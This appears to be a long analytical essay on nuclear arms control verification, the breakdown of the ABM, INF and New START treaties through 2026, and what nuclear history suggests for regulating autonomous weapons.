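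In tests at an American national laboratory, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Because the inspector sees counts rather than a yes or no, the host puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, which serves the same purpose as the unknown marbles in Alice's buckets. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping. They also did not cover the detector, power supply or cables, which a cheater might tamper with instead.

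Measuring less at a time does not guarantee secrecy. A single-pixel detector does not take a picture, but its readings from many positions might be combined into one. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explores this possibility.

Other researchers have worked on the lists of warheads that a treaty might require. A government that does not want to reveal where every warhead is could hand over an encrypted list that it cannot alter later, then unlock single entries when inspectors visit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working prototype that also uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the list complies with a treaty without opening it. The prototype includes a Russian encryption standard so that Russia would not have to rely on foreign algorithms. The proof covers only the list,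 so inspectors would need another way to detect any warhead the government left off it.

### From the laboratory to a treaty

No treaty inspection has yet used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, and no treaty has allowed inspectors to follow a warhead through dismantlement. Inspectors used neutron detectors for easier tasks: distinguishing SS-25 missiles from banned SS-20s under the INF Treaty, and confirming that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear under New START.

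Each experiment covered a different part of the job. On the Slava, scientists measured a real warhead but only had to detect it. The samples in Sarov contained real plutonium but nothing secret. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes an American demonstration in which Russian visitors saw an information barrier work on a classified plutonium item. The demonstration checked the item's attributes but did not match it to a template. The zero-knowledge tests used metal cubes. Sandia National Laboratories explored the procedure in a tabletop exercise in September 2014.

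A complete inspection would have to combine these parts. Inspectors would choose a reference warhead from a missile, guard it, compare other warheads with it and make sure nobody swapped them on the way to the dismantlement room. The Trilateral Initiative had planned something similar for plants that would turn secret plutonium parts into ordinary material. Inspectors would have checked every container going in, measured all the material coming out and gone inside once a year to look for hidden parts. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the initiative's model agreement could still serve as a basis for such inspections, but no nuclear power has signed an agreement based on it.

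## How the nuclear treaties broke down, 2002 to 2026

Methods for checking warheads kept improving after 2002, but the treaties that might have used them ended one by one. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START ran out in February 2026. Poor inspection was not the main reason any of the three ended.

### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

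The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that missile defences encourage larger arsenals. A country that strikes first faces only the missiles its enemy has left, so even a modest defence might stop much of the retaliation. The enemy will then want more missiles to compensate. The treaty therefore limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

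By 2001 the American government wanted a missile defence against North Korea and other small states, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal that December. Either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, so Bush was able to withdraw without accusing Russia of a violation.

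Russia's reaction was mild at first. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. Three weeks before the treaty lapsed, he signed a new treaty with Bush on deployed strategic warheads. The day after it lapsed, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. In March 2018 Putin presented several new long-range weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

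The missile defence the United States built is too small to explain this. Its 44 interceptors for long-range missiles can engage 11 warheads if crews fire four at each. If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of 1,550 Russian warheads, 155 would be left, and at least 144 of those would get through. China had more reason to worry, because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. Russia was probably more concerned about what the United States might build later, with no treaty in the way. President Trump's planned "Golden Dome", a missile shield partly based in space, makes that concern more reasonable than it was in 2002.

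### A missile tested in two halves

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty's ban began at a range of 500 kilometres and did not apply to missiles on ships and aircraft. Designers often test a naval missile from land first, so the treaty permitted such tests from a fixed launcher used only for testing.

According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia used this exception to develop a banned weapon. Russia first tested the 9M729 missile at ranges well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each series of tests could pass as legal on its own. American analysts had to work out that both involved the same missile.

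American press reports dated the first tests to 2008. The Obama administration began raising the matter with Moscow in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), and first accused Russia publicly in 2014, but did not name the missile. The Trump administration named it in late 2017. Coats described the tests a year later, in what The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) called the most detailed American account up to then.

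The US government needed time to be sure and had sources to protect. It may also have hoped to settle the matter quietly. But the secrecy let Russian officials say for years that they did not know which missile Washington meant. By the time Coats spoke, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. Press reports in early 2019 put the total at just under 100 missiles, about 5 per cent of what the Soviet Union had destroyed under the treaty.

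Russia denied violating the INF Treaty. American and Russian officials met in Moscow in September 2014, and Woolf (2014), in *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty*, records that the State Department found the exchange "useful" but was not reassured. The treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in November 2016 and also made no progress. In January 2019 the Russian army showed the missile's launch tube to journalists and foreign officers and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away. Measuring the tube would not have told visitors how far the missile could fly.

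### Drones, target missiles and a launcher's software

Russia responded with three accusations, about American armed drones, the target missiles used in missile-defence tests, and launchers at American missile-defence sites in Europe. The accusations were partly a diversion, but two of them exposed weaknesses in the 1987 INF Treaty.

The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. A large armed drone fits this definition. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, come back, a sensible distinction but not one in the definition. One-way attack drones, which Russia and Ukraine now launch at each other in large numbers, would fit even better. The treaty would probably have banned ground-launched ones with ranges over 500 kilometres, although nobody had them in mind in 1987.

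The launcher in Europe was the Mk-41, which on American warships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty banned ground launchers for such missiles. American officials said the European version lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. Russia could not check this from a photograph, and no inspectors had the right to look. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched Tomahawk from an Mk-41. The Pentagon said the test launcher differed from the system in Europe. This may well have been true, but a limit is hard to verify when the same hardware can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner has installed.

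### What detection achieved

An earlier violation had been corrected. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union tore the radar down. Gorbachev's government wanted new treaties with Washington, and the American government had made clear that the radar was an obstacle.

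In 2014 Russia wanted much less from the United States. It had just annexed Crimea and was already under sanctions. The United States had no ground-launched missile of this type to deploy quickly in response. Detection did not persuade Russia to give up the missile, but it helped keep the Western allies together, as NATO's foreign ministers showed in December 2018 when they agreed that Russia had broken the treaty.

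Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Its end left Russia's missiles in place and made them legal. It also allowed the United States to build its own, which mattered most in Asia because China had never joined the treaty. An American admiral had told Congress in 2017 that more than nine-tenths of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. Russia's breach gave the United States good legal grounds for leaving, but China's missiles would have been a strategic reason to leave even if Russia had complied.

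### New START without inspectors

New START nearly ended in 2021. Late in 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on all warheads, but Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed to a full five-year extension, and the treaty allowed no further extensions.

By then inspections had been on hold for almost a year because of the pandemic. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States was ready to resume them, but Russia refused. The State Department declared this a violation on 31 January 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Three weeks later Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting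 Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks. Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June. The commission that was supposed to resolve disputes stopped meeting.

In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But they could not certify compliance, because they thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might at times have slightly exceeded it. They did not think this threatened American security. Russia had said earlier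 that its rearmament stayed within the limits.

Routine maintenance could have caused a small excess. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. A submarine in long-term maintenance does not add to this total, because the crew removes its missiles. If a submarine with 16 missiles and four warheads on each returned to service, the total would rise by 64, and Russia would have to take about as many warheads off other missiles to stay within the limit. If Russia had still been fully implementing the treaty, it would have reported these movements.

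### The offer of an extra year

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the three limits for a year after the treaty expired, provided the United States avoided steps that would upset the existing balance. He did not offer to restore inspections. Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea. In January 2026 he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires."

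The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) summarises the American debate over the offer. Opponents said that accepting it would stop the United States from putting more warheads on its missiles in response to China, and that one renewal would lead to others. Some also doubted that Putin meant it, given the lack of verification. Supporters replied that the United States could go on planning and preparing for an increase during the year, and that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States could.

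The supporters had the better argument about delay. If adding warheads takes several years, as some of the opponents said, a year of preparation under the old limits would have caused little delay. But the benefit would also have been modest, because American satellites could probably have detected a large Russian build-up but not a small one, and a political promise would have been easy to abandon.

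Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi in early February but did not adopt one. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply to Putin, as Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that New START had left out Russia's short-range weapons and that China was expanding its arsenal without limits. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

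The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how far each side could exceed the old limits with warheads it already has.

| Possible additions | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 warheads | about 400 warheads |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 warheads |
| Bombers | up to 800 weapons | hundreds of weapons |

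The American land-based figure of 800 assumes that about half of the 400 missiles, which now carry one warhead each, could carry three (200 × 1 + 200 × 3). Loading the submarines would take many months, because each has to return to port. The bombers would be quickest to load, taking days or weeks, because hundreds of weapons are already stored at their bases. A full increase is unlikely, but each government now has to plan for the other attempting one.

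### From expiry to Shenzhen

In August 2026, six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were holding no talks on the subject. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers met in New York in October and published nothing about the meeting.

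American and Chinese officials were also talking quietly about nuclear testing. The United States accuses China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) quotes the head of the international test-monitoring organisation as saying that its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The network recorded two very small tremors on the day of the alleged test, but the organisation could not determine their cause. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests would allow on-site inspections in such cases, but it has not entered into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it.

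On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date and agreed no limits or cuts. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin afterwards acknowledged the declaration had no ambitious goals. It left out the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which the three countries had endorsed with France and Britain in 2022.

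The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a possible change in China's position. Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 weapons in its stockpile, still nearly three times as many as China has. Trump called large cuts "a hard thing" for him.

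The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would follow up on the leaders' discussion and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026). In early December there were still no negotiations on limits.

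### Why the agreements ended

American officials now usually point to China's growing arsenal. The Pentagon estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads and will have 1,000 by 2030. The day after New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control "can no longer be a bilateral issue" between Washington and Moscow.

A third power makes numerical limits much harder to agree on. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on equality with the United States. With 1,550 Russian and 600 Chinese warheads, the United States needs 2,150. Russia then builds up to 2,150, so the United States needs 2,750. No set of numbers satisfies both demands as long as China has any warheads. The governments could avoid this by deciding they need only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, but in November *Trump’s Nuclear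 Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) still found three contradictory sets of goals. Concern about China explains much of why the United States let the INF Treaty and New START end, but not why Russia suspended New START.

New technology contributed more directly to the end of the ABM Treaty than to the end of the others, because the United States wanted to build missile defenses that the treaty banned. The evidence for the other treaties is mixed. Drones were hard to fit into the INF Treaty's definitions, and New START did not cover some of Russia's new weapons. But Russia showed American inspectors its new gliding warhead, Avangard, in 2019 and accepted that missiles carrying it would count toward New START's limits. Two governments that wanted to keep a treaty could adapt it to at least some new weapons.

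General hostility best explains the suspension, since Putin cited American support for Ukraine as his reason. For decades the two governments had tried to keep arms control separate from their other disputes, a practice Ryabkov has rejected. China also broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Yet Washington and Moscow signed several treaties during the Cold War, when they were also hostile. Even during the war in Ukraine, Russia appears to have stayed near the warhead limit for years after it stopped inspections. Refusing inspectors was a visible way to punish the United States and cost Russia little, whereas a race to add warheads would have been expensive.

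Critics of arms control blame weak enforcement. Members of the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that agreements nobody can enforce "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". No court or police force can make a nuclear power comply, so the injured side can only retaliate, apply pressure or leave. The two Russian cases support Scharre and Lamberth's view that fear of retaliation keeps limits in place. Russia mostly kept to the limit on strategic warheads, where the United States could have responded to a breach by adding hundreds of its own, but it deployed the 9M729 missile, which the United States could not quickly answer in kind.

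These explanations fit together fairly well. Each treaty lasted while both governments thought its limits served them, and China's build-up, missile defence and the war in Ukraine changed that view for one side or the other. Inspections could not give a government a reason to keep to a treaty, even when they reassured it that the other side was complying.

### Whether the limits were worth having

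The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* credits the treaties with helping to reduce the world's nuclear arsenals, but much of that reduction was unilateral, so predictability is a stronger argument for them. For 15 years each government knew roughly how large the other's long-range force would be, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that both planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. Edward Ifft, a former American arms control official, writes in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) that both sides considered the monitoring highly successful. A government that doesn't know the size of its rival's force may build extra weapons against a threat that does not exist.

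An agreement can also be useful without being permanent. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31. Even if Russia began testing its banned missile in 2008, Europe had by then gone about two decades without a new race in intermediate-range missiles. The American critics are right that a treaty will not stop a government determined to break it, but most of the time neither government was determined to break these treaties.

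### Counting from orbit

Neither the American nor the Russian government is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon, so some researchers have looked for ways to do without them. Igor Morić of Princeton and a colleague at the Federation of American Scientists propose "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would agree to let each other use satellites, including commercial ones, to count silos, mobile launchers, submarine launchers and bombers. The INF Treaty's displays of mobile missiles for satellites were a small version of this.

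This could work well for launchers but much less well for warheads. Negotiators could return to START I's method of attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. An American submarine has 20 missiles, each carrying four or five warheads on average and able to carry eight. If the rule assumed full loads, the submarine would count as 160 warheads when it carried 80 to 100. Such a treaty would need higher ceilings than New START, or the two sides would have to alter their missiles to hold fewer warheads.

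The American findings for 2024 are a fair test of how well satellites and other remote methods work on their own. After more than a year without Russian data and four years without inspections, American officials could rule out a large violation but not a small one. That would probably be enough to verify a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but not a limit of 100.

Satellites also need legal protection. Like SALT I, New START banned interference with them, such as jamming, but that ban expired with the treaty. Any agreement that relied on satellites alone would have to restore the ban first.

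## The nuclear comparison in the autonomous weapons debate, 2012 to 2026

New START had been in force for less than two years when the campaign against autonomous weapons began. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Two days later the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which let the American armed forces develop such weapons if senior officials approved. Most of the argument since then has been over whether to adopt a new treaty or rely on national rules under existing law.

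Many of the campaign's organisers had worked on landmines and cluster munitions, and they took their precedents from the treaties banning those weapons. Nuclear history came into the debate mainly through scientists and security scholars, who drew different lessons from it.

### Who cited nuclear weapons, and why

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their main point about nuclear weapons was that they require expensive, hard-to-get materials, which autonomous weapons do not. They predicted that once a major power started mass production, autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They also noted that physicists had supported treaties against nuclear weapons in space, and wanted AI researchers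 to play a similar part.

If the materials needed for autonomous weapons make them cheap and widespread, a ban is more urgent but also harder to enforce.

Human Rights Watch's 2020 treaty proposals drew on nuclear agreements mostly for legal wording, along with the landmine, cluster munition and chemical weapons treaties. Such precedents show that lawyers can draft a clause, but the states with the weapons may still reject it.

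Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, compared the two cases more closely in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) and drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first is that norms backed by institutions can slow a weapon's spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, and today nine do. The second is that organised groups of experts can get arms control started, as American scientists did before the ABM Treaty by arguing that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The third is that complicated military systems have accidents nobody foresees, so a promise of meaningful human control will often be inadequate.

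The lesson about accidents is the easiest to apply to autonomous weapons, because it concerns complicated machines and the organisations that run them, whether or not the weapons are nuclear. It is also awkward for the campaign, whose main demand is the standard that Maas doubts. The lesson about norms is harder to transfer, because the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium did much to reinforce the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons.

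In their 2022 review of the whole history of arms control, Scharre and Lamberth thought the period around 1900 was a closer parallel to military AI than nuclear weapons were. Governments were then trying to control aircraft, submarines and gas, all products of a general industrial revolution. Between 1874 and 1938 the leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years, and many of the rules they agreed on did not survive the two world wars.

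Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison returned to the nuclear comparison in a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Fujimoto and Benz summarise the differences it describes between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons; AI is digital and needs far less physical infrastructure; and AI advances so fast that it may change during a negotiation. Kissinger and Allison still wanted the United States to start talks with China, which they considered the only other AI superpower. They were writing about advanced AI in general. The Cold War talks are a reasonable model for a technology that two countries dominate, but many more countries can build an armed drone that picks its own targets.

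In a recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contract terms that would have restricted fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Nuclear history has no close equivalent of a supplier trying to impose a limit that its own government had not accepted, because governments owned the bomb programmes from the start.

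Fujimoto and Benz make the strongest claim for the comparison, calling nuclear policy "a satisfactory template" for AI arms control. They chose it because the dangers are of similar size, because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and because AI researchers already know the basic ideas. The first reason may hold for AI that advises nuclear commanders, but it hardly applies to a loitering munition. The third supports using the comparison in teaching but is not evidence that it is correct. They concede that it may be too early for formal AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

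### What makes an agreement possible

Scharre and Lamberth ask whether restraint is desirable to states and whether it is feasible. To judge desirability, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems and how much they want their rivals to go without it. An agreement is feasible if states can set a clear limit, keep to it in practice, check that others do too, and get enough of the right countries to join.

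Gas and nuclear weapons show how the first part works. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but nothing else can do what they do, so their owners keep them. Gas is useful because it forces enemy soldiers into masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. But it seldom decides a battle, and most states have given it up. Submarines show that an agreement can be desirable but not feasible. Between the world wars, states agreed that a submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do so was an easy target, and in wartime states stopped following the rule.

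The test explains the past better than it predicts the future. Nobody can measure a weapon's horribleness separately from whether states banned it, and Scharre and Lamberth admit that the results are not always logical. States have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers but not bullets that kill them, and police may use tear gas on rioters although soldiers may not use it on enemy troops.

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, focus on one obstacle, the conflict between proving compliance and protecting military secrets. A deal is possible only if a government can safely allow enough access to expose cheating in time. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. By their count, these contests account for almost 40 per cent of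 the world's arming over two centuries.

Rivals needed little access to verify limits on missile silos, because satellites could count them without anyone's permission. They need much more for an autonomous drone, because an inspector may have to examine the software that recognises targets. States can tolerate little access of this kind, because an enemy could also use that software to learn how to disguise a tank so that the drone ignored it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that new technology can change this balance in either direction, since better satellites reduce the access a rival needs and technology that makes hiding easier increases it.

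Weapons that resemble civilian products add to the difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties usually grouped under the term "dual use". The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. Monitors need more access when the two look alike. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. In the inequality above, difficulty in telling the versions apart raises *m* and widespread use lowers *t*, so a technology with both is the worst case.

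### Military value and the number of states

Countries with nuclear weapons value them highly but have still accepted limits on them, partly because the value of each extra warhead falls quickly. A country that can already destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack gains little from another 500 warheads, so it gives up little by accepting a ceiling. There is no obvious number of autonomous weapons beyond which more would add little. An army that can use 10,000 attack drones can probably use 20,000, and if jamming cuts the operators' radio links, the drones that can finish the attack alone are worth more. An army would therefore give up much more by accepting a numerical ceiling.

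Supporters of a treaty answer that they do not want to ban most of these weapons. A rule against machines that target people would still allow missile defences and many anti-vehicle weapons, and the experience with gas shows that states will sometimes give up a useful weapon. This answer works well for missile defences but less well for the infantry war in Ukraine, where a weapon that could not target people would be much less useful. The American government also argues that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, cites an agreed principle that the technology can help armies comply with the laws of war. If that proves true, a broad ban could increase harm to civilians.

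The Cold War treaties needed two governments to agree. Suppose, using an invented figure for illustration, that each party to a treaty has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to it for ten years, independently of the others. The chance that every party does so is 0.95², or 90 per cent, with two parties, and 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, with twenty. Real decisions are not independent, since one country's breach may provoke others, and this makes the problem worse in some cases.

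A treaty with many parties can survive a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention outlasted Syria's use of gas, and nearly every country still belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though North Korea left and built nuclear weapons. A few large powers also matter much more than the rest. If the United States, China and Russia accepted a limit, other countries would find it harder to justify ignoring it. So far, two of those three have opposed new binding rules.

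### Where to draw the line

The INF Treaty set its threshold at a range of 500 kilometres. Russia and the United States argued about whether particular missiles had crossed it, and drones later exposed a gap in the definitions, but the threshold itself was clear. Scharre and Lamberth think that clear and simple rules such as "no gas" hold up best. A "no AI" rule would not be clear, because there is no agreed definition of AI.

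In December 2025, the Geneva expert group was working on a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This definition covers a drone that searches for its own targets. It seems to leave out a drone whose operator chose the target and a system that only recommends targets, however quickly people approve them.

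According to the Lieber Institute, Israel's Lavender system produced tens of thousands of possible human targets in the war in Gaza, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. At that rate, one person could approve 30,000 targets in about four 40-hour weeks. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to Lavender because a person made each decision, though human control was mostly nominal. The definition of autonomous weapons does cover the Phalanx gun, which few people want to ban.

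American officials argue against any fixed standard of control. They say the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, a system defending a base against drones may need less human judgment than a loitering munition over a city. This is a reasonable description of military practice, but it gives other states very little basis for holding the United States to account.

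The clearest rule would probably be a ban on machines that use sensors to target people. This also fits Scharre and Lamberth's advice to define bans on new technology by a weapon's purpose and leave out technical details that may soon change. The 1899 Hague ban, for example, covered projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. A rule about purpose would still leave hard cases, such as a drone that attacks a car because of its shape and kills the people inside.

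### Materials and civilian use

The 2015 letter was right that autonomous weapons require nothing as scarce as the plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. A small drone can run on the kind of processor found in consumer electronics. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from some of these chips. Such restrictions might help to control the largest AI systems, but they would do little about a drone that only needs to recognise a truck.

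Scarcity of materials matters most when the aim is to keep a weapon from people who want it, and less when the aim is to persuade armies to go without a weapon they can already get. Landmines are cheap and easy to make, yet most countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The lack of scarce materials in autonomous weapons therefore rules out something like nuclear safeguards, but not every kind of treaty.

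Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but the nuclear industry is small and fairly separate from the rest of the economy, and instruments can distinguish reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium. Image-recognition software is a much harder case on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, because farmers, delivery companies and photographers use similar programs and many of the same drones.

Civilian drones are a smaller obstacle to a treaty than they appear, because the treaty need not cover farm drones. States had no trouble defining bombers without restricting civilian aircraft, and Scharre and Lamberth conclude that civilian use did not cause the bans on industrial-age weapons to fail. An inspector can usually recognise a drone with an explosive charge. The hard part is telling whether it picks its own targets, which requires distinguishing between military drones with different software.

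### Revulsion and retaliation

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, and the neutron bomb later drew huge protests before any army had deployed one in Europe. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines that kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", in a statement reported by WZDM, an American television station. A 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed using such weapons.

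It is less clear that this opposition would decide the outcome. Gas and blinding lasers cause distinctive injuries, but an autonomous drone kills with the same explosive as a remotely controlled one. The outrage is about how the machine came to fire, which a photograph cannot show. The neutron bomb is a discouraging example, because protests kept it out of West Germany while the United States built about 700 warheads at home. Campaigners can fairly reply that revulsion may grow after a massacre that people can trace to an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the full horror of gas and nuclear weapons became apparent only after their use. But a treaty that had to wait for such a massacre would no longer be preventive.

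Fear of retaliation has probably restrained armies more than revulsion has. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to bomb German cities in return. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against armies that could have retaliated with gas. Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case, since a country that started a nuclear war might not survive it.

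Retaliation with autonomous weapons would be much less frightening than nuclear retaliation, and the victim might not know that an autonomous weapon had been used. A drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage as one flown by a soldier, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Fear of retaliation also protects only those who can retaliate, so it would do little for civilians facing a government with drones.

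Another motive for mutual restraint is to avoid an expensive race that leaves nobody better off. The leading naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 largely for this reason. For this motive to work with autonomous weapons, governments must believe that their rivals will catch up. An article in War on the Rocks about AI verification warns that they may not believe this, because a government may hope that winning an AI race will give it a lasting monopoly, whereas some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability. It recommends borrowing nuclear experts' methods for thinking about inspection without assuming that the strategic situation is the same. This caution seems right for frontier AI, but a lasting monopoly in drones is unlikely because armies on both sides of a long war quickly copy each other's designs.

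### The agreements that never happened

Most of these comparisons start from agreements that states reached, which can make ordinary events look like causes. In a hypothetical set of 100 military rivalries, 10 end in an arms control agreement, and in 8 of those 10, scientists from the two sides had met beforehand. Scientists had also met in 72 of the 90 rivalries that produced no agreement. The proportion is 80 per cent in both groups, so the meetings made no visible difference, but someone who studied only the agreements might think they were important. Maas's lesson about expert communities and the belief that inspections make treaties last would both need to be tested with this kind of comparison.

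Scharre and Lamberth avoid part of this problem by including failures, such as the medieval popes' ban on using crossbows against Christians, which armies ignored. But they study only cases in which somebody tried to restrain a weapon, leaving out the many rivalries in which nobody did. Coe and Vaynman instead ask why countries so often arm when they could save money by agreeing not to.

A wider range of cases can also make arms control look more achievable. In a 2021 article in War on the Rocks, Egel and Vaynman found that states have reached agreements when relations were tense as well as good, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Vaynman's 2026 book connects agreements with domestic upheaval, such as a new leader or social unrest, which makes a rival's future behaviour uncertain. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored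 agreements, while those that used to expect deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with strict inspection.

The INF Treaty fits the second pattern well. The missiles it covered were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, when the Soviet negotiators walked out, but the government in Moscow had changed. If Vaynman is right, a weapon's properties can show which agreements would be workable but are little help in predicting when rivals will want one.

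### Why campaigners prefer lasers and landmines

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the campaign's favourite precedent, and Human Rights Watch devoted a 2015 paper, *Precedent for Preemption*, to it. States banned this new weapon before anyone had used it in battle. They adopted the ban by consensus as a protocol to the CCW, and they now discuss autonomous weapons under the same convention and the same consensus rule. The major military powers accepted the ban, including the United States, which had been developing such lasers.

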